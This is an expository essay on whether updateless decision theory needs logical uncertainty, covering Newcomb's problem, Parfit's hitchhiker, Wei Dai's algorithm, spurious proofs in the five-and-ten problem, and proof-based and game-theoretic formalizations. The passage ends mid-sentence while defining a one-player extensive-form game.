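# Does updateless decision theory need logical uncertainty? Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the assumption that the agent is given

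## The two problems and the question about them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about the outcomes. Under most theories, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. A UDT agent uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and does what looks best given those probabilities. Dai's agent is also a program with access to its own source code, and it reasons under uncertainty about what follows from that program's giving one output or another. Whether UDT needs this addition is disputed, and the dispute depends largely on two short thought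 experiments.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). In other versions the predictor is an alien called Omega. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, box B in the original also stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to try to decide by flipping a coin. Later versions tend to drop this condition.

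Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the hitchhiker will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give it to her. Nobody can enforce the deal once they get there, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, so in effect she rescues only people she predicts will pay. For the hitchhiker, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Arbital also stipulates that the hitchhiker places no value on keeping promises as such; otherwise the case would be easy. In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, quoted in AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the price is $100, the driver is very good at reading facial microexpressions, and both parties are perfectly selfish.

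Derek Parfit's original story, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is milder than the modern version. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he offers the only other driver nearby a great reward, payable at his home, to rescue him. Parfit gives no sums or odds. The driver has no special gift for detecting lies, but the man cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The man also knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert. Parfit used the story to examine the view that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. On that view, he argued, the man has good reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, but paying afterwards would still be irrational. In the modern version, the question is whether the agent should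 pay once he is safely in the city, rather than whether he should become trustworthy.

Two standard theories apply to both problems. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their causal effects. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has left and no act can change what box B holds. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever *p* is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Box B is 99% likely to be full if the agent one-boxes, for an expected $990,000, and 1% likely to be full if the agent two-boxes, for an expected $11,000 including box A. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. In the hitchhiker's case, both theories recommend against paying. The agent in the city has already been rescued,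 so paying can neither cause the rescue nor provide evidence about whether it will happen, and the act affects only the $1,000. An EDT agent that noticed itself refusing would conclude, as Arbital puts it, that the driver had misread its face, not that it was back in the desert. An agent that follows either theory and can foresee that it will refuse therefore cannot honestly promise to pay.

EDT succeeds in Newcomb's problem and fails in Parfit's hitchhiker because the hitchhiker makes an observation before choosing. A variant of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher (2006) shows the effect of such an observation. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave box A. Here EDT leads to two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to the hitchhiker's. The match is close, because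 in each problem a benefit worth a million depends on whether the agent would give up a thousand after seeing that it already has the benefit. Under their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to UDT, the agent leaves the thousand in box A and pays the driver.

Some reject that verdict. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Participants in the debate about logical uncertainty mostly grant that a good theory should lead to one-boxing and to paying, but they disagree about how much the theory must include to produce those choices.

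### Policies, updating and logical uncertainty

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, the agent learns nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy amounts to an act. The hitchhiker might observe "I am in the city", and the policies worth comparing are paying after that observation and keeping the money.

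An updateless agent grades policies by their expected utility under the prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. In *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, riceissa (2019) offers a practical test based on a theory's formula for expected utility. If the probabilities in the formula are conditional on the observation, the theory is "updateful", as CDT and EDT are; otherwise it is updateless. riceissa compares updatelessness to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the principles of their society before they know their own place in it.

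The word "updateless" misleads a little, because an updateless agent does not ignore what it sees. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" is a policy. It responds to the weather, and under the prior it beats both "always take one" and "never take one" for anybody who dislikes getting wet and dislikes carrying umbrellas. In a case like that, updating and not updating lead to the same conduct. They come apart when something else in the world depends on what the agent *would* do after an observation, as the driver's decision does. Graded from the desert, the policy of paying costs $1,000 and buys a very likely rescue. Graded from the city, it just costs $1,000. (Dai's theory of 2009 compared single outputs for the input that the agent had received. His revision of 2010, UDT1.1, compares whole policies.)

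Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic or computation already settles, and the definition of updateless choice does not mention it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses the example of whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. Somebody who has not calculated the digit can reasonably give each answer a probability of one half, and can later calculate it and be certain. Uncertainty about a coin under a cup is different because a coin that fell heads could have fallen tails without contradiction, whereas no consistent description of the world contains a different millionth digit of pi.

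The same goes for programs. Suppose you have a program's complete source code and its input, and the program takes a week to run. The code and the input already determine the output, but until the week is over you can have only an opinion about it. If the program is the one that makes your decisions, that opinion is about what you will decide.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow opinions of this kind. Its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, so an agent that obeyed them would know every digit of pi and the output of every program that halts. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* refers to an argument that, for this reason, no probability function of the sort Yudkowsky and Soares want can exist. Their own paper gives a partial reply, which is that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture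 is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is decent evidence that such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't show how to formalize it. In 2009, Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem and gave his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to stand in for the missing solution.

### The exchange of March 2019

The question of whether UDT needs any of this came up in the comments on riceissa's comparison of 16 March 2019. Dai explained there why he did not share the FDT paper's emphasis on counterfactuals drawn from causal graphs. He preferred "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution", in which the agent treats "my program gives this output" as a proposition, assigns it a probability, and conditions on it as it would on any other evidence. Dai found this simpler and knew of no compelling argument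 for the causal style, though he conceded that evidential UDT had unresolved problems of its own.

Chris Leong, another contributor to the forum, then asked why the theory included logical uncertainty. Most of the common problems, such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, did not seem to him to require it.

Dai answered that the theory needs a formal definition of "I make this decision", because an agent has to condition on that statement to compute the decision's expected utility. He preferred a statement with no pronoun, "source code X outputs action or policy Y", to making "I" a primitive element in the agent's picture of the world, which he thought "runs into all kinds of problems" (he did not list them). Once X is fixed, the statement is true or false as a matter of logic, so an agent can condition on it only if its probabilities allow for uncertainty about logic.

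Leong still could not see why, in a typical case, anyone would need logical uncertainty to work out what follows if a program gives a certain output. He asked whether some simple problem required it, or whether the need came from trying to solve the general case.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied by pointing to the action that the agent does not take. Suppose that the agent is going to choose A over B. Its code has only one possible output, so a sufficiently close look at the code would reveal that "the agent chooses B" is logically inconsistent. Yet the agent has to consider how good B would be in order to choose well. The definition of conditional probability shows where the trouble lies:

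P(outcome | B) = P(outcome and B) / P(B)

If the agent is certain that it will not choose B, then P(B) = 0 and the fraction is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares face this problem when they formalize EDT, and they exclude any action that has probability 0. They note that EDT leads to one-boxing unless the agent is already certain that it will two-box. Parfit discussed a related difficulty in 1984. He considered whether his hitchhiker could simply decide to keep the promise, since that would be better for him, and answered that a man who knows he will not keep a promise cannot decide to keep it.

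Leong wondered whether one has to reason about inconsistent situations at all, or whether the question could be turned into one about consistent situations. He had sketched a way to do this about six weeks earlier in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million can infer that it will one-box, so strictly it has nothing left to choose. Leong's post proposes erasing part of the agent's knowledge, so that it compares its options from an imagined state of mind in which more than one of them is still consistent with what it knows. Dai responded in the thread only by pointing to an example in his 2009 post.

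Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, later agreed with much of what Leong had said. He wrote that one can formalize UDT in a more standard game-theoretic setting, and that this is enough to deal with many problems like Parfit's hitchhiker. But that setting assumes a lot about the world, including the identity of the agent, and explaining where this structure comes from requires a different approach. Demski added in another comment under the same post that labels such as CDT and UDT name general ideas, not specific formalisms, and that the same decision problem can be represented as a game, a causal network, a program or a logical theory. If he is right, Dai and Leong were to some extent answering different questions, since Leong wanted to know what it takes to solve two particular problems and Dai wanted a definition of choice for an agent that can identify itself only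 by its source code.

### Three jobs for logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty has three uses in these arguments, and a theory might need it for one but not the others. Nobody in the thread separates these uses; the distinction is an attempt to sort out what the participants disagreed about.

One job is to give meaning to the words "if I chose otherwise", which is the subject of Dai's first answer and Bensinger's reply. An agent that is unsure of its own output gives one-boxing and two-boxing each a positive probability, so the fraction above has a value again. A game gets the same result by stipulation, because its description includes the player's options and nobody asks whether the player's source code rules one of them out. Even with positive probabilities, the value may not be sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that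 she takes the $1, she probably has a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000, but if she simply took the $1 she would be poorer. They direct the example at EDT, but an agent that conditions on the output of its own code could in principle draw the same bad inference. For this first job, then, logical uncertainty makes the question well-formed but only partly answers it.

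Another job is to find out what depends on the agent. In Dai's 2009 post, the choice of an output affects every program that calls the agent's code as a subroutine, any program that calls a different subroutine which always gives the same output, and any program that uses, say, only the first bit of that output. To recognize such relations, the agent must do mathematics that it may be unable to finish. For instance, in the example to which Dai referred Leong, the predictor is a subroutine, and the agent has to examine it to judge how accurately it tracks the agent's own choice. The usual versions of Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker include the predictor's 99% accuracy in the story, so the agent doesn't have to work it out.

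The remaining job is to represent facts that the agent cannot compute and that may have nothing to do with its own code. For example, a prize may depend on the parity of the millionth digit of pi when the agent has no time to calculate it. Dai devised a problem along these lines, discussed in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, in which a digit of pi replaces a coin flip and the agent must settle on a decision procedure before it has the resources to work the digit out. Here the prior itself has to contain logical uncertainty, and making "I" a primitive would not help. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker contain no fact of this kind. The predictor and the driver are wrong about one time in a hundred, which an ordinary probability can express.

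## Why the theory was written with logical uncertainty

Dai wrote UDT as a design for a program, and most of the theory's reliance on logical uncertainty comes from that. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output, Y. Running S to see its output would not help, because the question is what S ought to be.

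### Dai's algorithm and its revision

Before any input arrives, S contains a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function. Each world program is a candidate description of the whole universe as a computation, and may include S as a subroutine. Dai calls the complete record of a program's run an execution history. The utility function takes one history for each world program and returns a number. If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a probability for each world program and a utility for each history.

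When X arrives, S does the following:

1. It lists the outputs Y that it could return.
2. For each Y, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine examines the world programs and gives a probability distribution over their execution histories, on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
3. S multiplies the utility of each combination of histories by its probability under that supposition, and adds up the results.
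4. S returns the output with the highest total.

S does not update the probabilities of the world programs on X in any of these steps. If a world program never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on what S would return for X, it runs the same way whatever Y is. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and S can ignore it without first setting its probability to zero.

Dai used an urn to show that this procedure reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning where the situation calls for it. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states the probability that the next ball will be red, and its accuracy is scored logarithmically. S gets the best average score over all possible orders of drawing by giving the same probability a Bayesian would, which is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. This is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn.

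McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* gives the theory in standard notation. In the 2009 version, UDT1, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The algorithm picks the Y that maximizes the sum of M(X, Y, E) times U(E) over all E.

Dai revised this in 2010 because of a case with two copies of the agent. One copy receives the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must go left or right without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they go different ways. Suppose copy 1 considers going left. If this implies that copy 2 also goes left, then by symmetry both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 goes right, both options look worth $10, so copy 1 may as well go left. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also goes left, so they get nothing.

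UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole policy before it looks at the input. With *f* for a policy, the expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm finds the policy with the highest value and returns the output that policy assigns to X. In the case of the copies, there are four policies, two of which have the copies choose differently. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie between those two policies the same way, and each gets $10.

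For every policy, including those the agent will not follow, M must give a full probability distribution over the histories of every world program. McAllister's formulas do not specify how to obtain these distributions. They do not require M to have complete access to the world programs' source code, and they contain no term for the probability that the agent will follow *f*. An agent could get M by conditioning a single large distribution on "S follows *f*", but it could also use some other method.

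Dai wanted M to be as general as possible because his proposed default setting for decision theory was Max Tegmark's "Level 4 Multiverse", in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent with preferences over all of mathematics would need a way to handle logical uncertainty in any mathematical domain. Dai described even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder.

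### Newcomb's problem as a world program

Newcomb's problem needs only a few lines. Vladimir Slepnev wrote it in much this form in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), with a predictor who is always right:

```
def world():
    box_A = 1000
    if S("two boxes") == "one-box":     # the prediction
        box_B = 1000000
    else:
        box_B = 0
    if S("two boxes") == "one-box":     # the act
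        return box_B
    return box_A + box_B
```

The program calls S twice with the same input, once to fill box B and once to act. If S returns "one-box", the first call puts $1,000,000 in box B, the second leaves box A behind, and the program returns 1,000,000. If S returns "two-box", the first call leaves box B empty, the second takes both boxes, and the program returns 1,000. S therefore returns "one-box". A CDT agent compares the two acts while holding the contents of box B fixed. In this program, that comparison requires the same code to give different answers to the same input.

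For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent can use two world programs. One is the program above, with probability 0.99. The other, with probability 0.01, is the same except that the predictor fills box B exactly when S returns "two-box". The totals are then:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

M is barely needed here. Once the agent supposes an output, each program has exactly one possible history, so every probability M supplies for that program is 0 or 1. The predictor's unreliability appears as an ordinary probability over world programs. The calculation never uses an estimate of how likely S is to one-box.

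M matters more in counterfactual mugging, which Dai used as his first example. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. In Dai's program the prediction is a separate subroutine, and S has to judge its accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and *q* the probability that Omega predicts payment if S refuses. Paying costs $50 on average and gains $5,000(*p* − *q*), so paying is the better policy whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than one percentage point. An agent that cannot run the subroutine to the end is logically uncertain, in the plain sense, about its output, so it has to estimate *p* and *q*.

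### The case for necessity, and the five-and-ten problem

Many who work on UDT hold that it cannot be fully formalized without a robust theory of logical uncertainty. They argue that a UDT agent must compute expected values over all the worlds it considers possible, and that what happens in those worlds depends partly on its own actions. The agent does not yet know those actions, since the computation is supposed to find them, so it has to model itself as an algorithm whose output is uncertain. Dai's wish to condition on "S outputs Y" also requires the agent to treat its output as uncertain. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a UDT agent as conditioning on the statement that its algorithm always follows a given policy.

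All of these statements except one contradict the agent's own code. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that some counterpossibles are quite intuitive. If P equalled NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This would still sound right even if somebody proved that P and NP differ. But in formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, so after such a proof it would be just as valid to conclude that the cryptography would be fine.

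An agent that evaluates its options by proof runs into this problem immediately. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if S returns Y, the world program returns *u*". Such a statement is false only if S returns Y and the world program returns something other than *u*, so if S does not return Y, the statement is true for every *u*. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always answers "Low", in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Somebody uses proof search to find the program's best available answer and checks Med before High. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs, proves that the program does not answer Med. It therefore also proves that if the program answers Med, the payoff is 3, and the search returns Med as the best answer.

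In the five-and-ten problem, an agent does this to itself. The world program pays 5 if S takes the five and 10 if S takes the ten, and S can read both programs. For each option it keeps the first payoff that it can prove, and it then takes the option with the higher payoff. It ought to take the ten. Benson-Tilsen shows how it may take the five, with the help of Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if there is a PA proof of Q, then Q", then PA proves Q. The argument goes as follows:

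1. PA proves that if S takes the five, the payoff is 5, and S finds this proof.
2. Suppose that PA also proves "S takes the five". Then PA proves that S does not take the ten.
3. PA then proves "if S takes the ten, the payoff is 0", because the first half of that statement is false.
4. If S finds this proof before it finds the proof that the ten pays 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so PA proves "if there is a PA proof that S takes the five, then S takes the five". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that S takes the five.

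S then takes the five, although it has proved nothing false. The statement that the ten would pay 0 is true in the logician's sense because S leaves the ten, and S leaves the ten because it proved that statement. Such statements are called spurious counterfactuals. The argument does not work for every agent, because step 4 requires S to establish that its search would find the proof of 0 before any proof of 10. If step 4 always worked, the same argument would also show that S takes the ten, and PA would contradict itself.

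Slepnev gave a more alarming version in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first. The agent receives a proof from a separate proof searcher that some option is best, and takes that option if the proof is valid. Slepnev constructs a searcher that looks for a proof that the option worth 5 is best. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The searcher finds it, and the agent correctly confirms that it is valid and takes 5 instead of 10. So even a mathematical intuition module guaranteed to return only valid arguments can lead the agent to choose the worse option.

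Slepnev thought this could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The proof that the 10 is better must cover that calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can skip it. If a designer lets the module look first at actions likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first.

### Proof search without probabilities

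The same line of work produced a remedy that does not use probabilities. Slepnev's 2010 agent looks for proofs up to a fixed length that link each action to a payoff, then performs the action with the highest payoff it has found. He stressed that the agent can read all of the code, so "there's absolutely no uncertainty involved anywhere". In Newcomb's problem it proves that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000, so it takes one box. It could find a spurious proof only if it could prove that it would not take some action. But then it could also prove that the action would pay any sum. Because it acts on the highest payoff it finds, it would take that action after all, and PA would have proved something false.

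The limit on the length of proofs was an arbitrary number that did not come from the problem. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) Slepnev removed it by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No real computer can do this in general. With the oracle's help, the agent can learn whether PA proves a statement, however long the proof might be. It then follows three rules:

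1. If PA proves that S does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff such that PA proves "if S takes this action, the world program returns this payoff". (If there is none for some action, the agent gives up.)
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Vladimir Nesov devised the first rule, called "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the rule prevents PA from proving that the agent will avoid a particular action.

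Slepnev proved that this agent takes one box. From the code of the world program alone, PA proves that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. Suppose PA also proved some other payoff for one-boxing, say 42. The world program cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that S does not one-box. The first rule would then make S one-box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box. PA cannot carry out this last step, because it cannot prove its own soundness.

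The same method works for Parfit's hitchhiker. A short world program can call S with the input "in the city" to decide whether the driver stops, and call it again to decide whether she gets her money. If the driver is always right, PA proves that paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another way to get the effect of the chicken rule. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would find that proof in its first round. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for a class of simple agents that know their own search order, only strategies of this sort guarantee the best result.

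These models settle part of the dispute between Dai and Leong. They contain source code, deterministic worlds and an agent that can read everything, and the agent one-boxes without using degrees of belief. Newcomb's problem therefore does not require logical uncertainty in the sense of probabilities for logical statements, even for an agent that knows itself only as a program. It does require an account of what would follow if the program gave another output, and the proof-based account works only because the agent cannot prove in advance what it will do. Slepnev described the oracle as keeping determinism just out of the formal system's reach. One could call this inability to prove the output logical uncertainty too, but it is much weaker than a probability distribution over mathematical statements.

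This method has its own problems. Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that nobody knows whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The method also needs a proof for every action. The predictor's 1% error rate is not a major obstacle, because the world program can return the average payoffs, 990,000 and 11,000. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that proofs may be missing where chance plays a larger part, or where other agents are searching for proofs about what the UDT agent will do. They expected that an agent in such settings would have to maximize expected utility given the logical fact that S returns Y. This again raises the question of what to do when that fact has probability 0.

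Spurious counterfactuals can still arise when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post gives an example in which the world program pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A faulty intuition module assigns 99% probability to "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, the payoff is 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true. Scoring the module by how often the statements it rates as likely are true would therefore not reveal the fault. To guide choices well, M's probabilities must do more than accurately reflect which logical statements are true.

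### Intervening and conditioning

FDT handles the impossible suppositions by intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an action *a*, after observations *x*, in a form that fits all of the rival theories:

EU(a) = Σ_j P(a ↪ o_j ; x) · U(o_j)

The o_j are the possible outcomes, and P(a ↪ o_j ; x) is the probability of an outcome in the hypothetical situation in which the agent does *a*. The theories disagree about how to construct that situation. In EDT the agent conditions on the act, so the term becomes P(o_j | x, a). FDT's own rule is

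FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

Here P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for a graph of what depends on what, and V for the utility of the outcome. The operation do(N = n), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a node N of the graph to the value n, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes everything downstream. A CDT agent performs this operation on its physical act, while an FDT agent performs it on the output of its decision function, which is why FDT appears on both sides of the formula. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that output to both the prediction and the act, so setting the output to "one-box" changes both.

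Intervention and conditioning lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and causes cancer in 99% of those who have it, while 1% of people without it get cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent treats smoking as evidence of the lesion and abstains. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute or predict its decision function, so the graph has no arrow from the function's output to the lesion.

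This works if somebody supplies the graph. Soares and Fallenstein found two obstacles to a graph-based UDT, and both apply to FDT. The agent would have to build the graph from a description of its environment, which involves recognizing where its own algorithm is running. It would also need a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph should have arrows to the opponent from the agent's algorithm and from a source of randomness, but no known procedure draws them. In effect, whoever draws the graph has already decided what depends on the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, though they regard the difficulty as technical. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory,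 and Artificial Agents* treats it as one of the theory's main challenges.

Conditioning, which Dai preferred, avoids the graph but needs a source of logical probabilities. None was ready in 2009. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an algorithm called logical induction that produces them. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It adjusts the prices over time so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of any provable statement approaches $1. Long before there is a proof, prices reflect any pattern an efficient trader could exploit. If the digits of pi look random to every such trader, a share in the statement that some very distant digit is a 7 will cost about 10 cents.

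Logical induction could do much of what Dai left to his subroutine, but its probabilities are least reliable where a decision needs them. An agent that reliably takes the ten will push the probability of "S takes the five" towards zero. The expected payoff given that S takes the five is then a ratio of two tiny quantities, and it can be badly wrong because traders have almost nothing to gain from correcting it. The chicken rule can be adapted to probabilities by having the agent immediately take any action that has probability 0. Writing about an earlier framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, Benson-Tilsen warns that this may only raise the action's probability from zero to something infinitesimal.

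A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random so that every action keeps a reasonable probability. In Newcomb's problem this can fail even when all the probabilities are accurate. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes but takes only one on a random thousandth of occasions. The predictor knows the agent's habits but cannot foresee the random draws. When the agent takes one box, it finds the box empty, because the predictor expected it to take two. The agent correctly concludes that one-boxing tends to pay nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it keeps taking both. If the predictor's simulation shared the same random draws, the agent would learn that one-boxing pays $1 million. This difficulty came up in the discussion of Slepnev's oracle model, when one participant proposed random behaviour as a device for proofs. The reply was that the proposal solves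 Newcomb's problem if the agent and its simulated copy deviate together, but that this is too much to assume.

Abram Demski nevertheless defends a form of conditioning. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he holds that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones in real situations, because otherwise somebody could offer it a set of bets that it is sure to lose. His main worry is the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a result of inconsistent reasoning. By an argument much like the one in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that respects logic proves that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It therefore doesn't cross, although crossing would have been safe. Demski suggests treating counterfactuals as basic instead of computing them from conditional probabilities, so that the two can differ in hypothetical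 situations like this one. He had not yet constructed an agent that does this.

### Suppositions that stay consistent

In 2019 Leong asked whether the agent could avoid reasoning about impossible situations altogether. He proposed that the agent set aside part of its knowledge until more than one option is consistent with the rest. This proposal suits the simple world program well. The two payoffs in Newcomb's problem follow from the code of the world program alone, without the code of S. An agent that set aside its own code could therefore still work them out, and neither output would contradict anything it still knew.

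It is harder to say how much the agent should set aside. If the predictor runs a differently written program that always gives the same answer as S, the agent has to study its own code to discover the match, and in doing so it might also learn what its answer will be.

Jessica Taylor described two other ways to avoid the problem in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). She imagines a robot that learns its own source code and then takes some action X. Later it simulates the code and finds that the code outputs X. The robot would still like to say that it could have done Y, but a world in which the same code outputs Y is incoherent, and Taylor argues that reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction.

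Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. While deciding, the robot did not know what it would do, so it could choose by considering what would follow from each action. Taylor counts proof-based UDT as essentially this approach. One problem is that the options depend on what the observer knows. An observer with more computing power, or the robot itself a little later, will know that only X was possible and will have trouble judging whether X was a good choice. The approach also leaves the problem of spurious counterfactuals unsolved. Taylor thinks it leads most naturally to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, in which the agent updates on its observations. Such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen the coin land heads, though it would have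 agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

Taylor had come to prefer her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had done Y, its policy would have been different, and since no program can produce two different policies, its source code would have been different too. The robot would have seen that different code when it looked. The programmers would have written something else, and the change may reach back to earlier events or even to the initial conditions of the universe, but none of this is contradictory. A proof that the actual code outputs X no longer makes the alternative meaningless, because in the alternative the robot does not run that code. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule becomes unnecessary. The approach fits updateless decision theory because it supposes a change to the whole policy.

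Yudkowsky and Soares had considered something similar, a version of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the function that the agent actually has. The agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like another one, which is again impossible. On Taylor's view, this objection no longer holds because the predictor would have examined the other code from the beginning.

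A commenter on Taylor's post had a different worry. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and learned that going left always pays 10. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which its code goes right despite that experience. The most plausible such world may be very unlike the real one, and going right may pay 100 there. The agent would then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual circumstances. Taylor agreed that this was a problem but replied that the rival view is stranger, because under it the agent must imagine that code which really does maximize its payoff picks the worse option. The commenter was not persuaded and, while admitting that the argument was loose, suggested that such an agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time.

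Taylor did not claim to have a finished theory. One gap is that her account does not determine which code the agent would have had. It might be a program that differs from the real one in a single output, or one produced by a quite different process. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because the world program uses only what S returns. Any code that returns "two-box" earns $1,000, and any code that returns "one-box" earns $1,000,000.

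## Newcomb's problem as a one-player game

The world program for Newcomb's problem uses only what S returns, so one can leave out the code of S and list the answers the agent could give, as game theorists do when they describe a player. AlephNeil, a contributor to LessWrong, took this approach in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), which presents UDT with tree diagrams. He said in the comments that he saw no need to discuss logical uncertainty to explain what UDT is. Slepnev gave a fuller definition in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), posted under his forum name, cousin_it.

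### Slepnev's model

A game in extensive form is a tree. Play starts at the root, follows one branch at each node and ends at a leaf, which carries a utility. In Slepnev's version there is one player, and the tree has the following features:

- At a chance node, each branch has a probability.
- At a decision node, the player picks the branch.
- Every decision node belongs to an information set. The player knows which set she is in, but not which node of the set she is at.
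- The game may have imperfect recall, which means that the player can forget where she has been or what she did there.
- The player uses a behavioural strategy. For each information set she has a probability for each option, and she makes a fresh random draw every time she reaches a node in that set.

The solution is the ex ante optimum, the strategy with the highest expected utility as computed from the root. For a strategy *b*, this utility is

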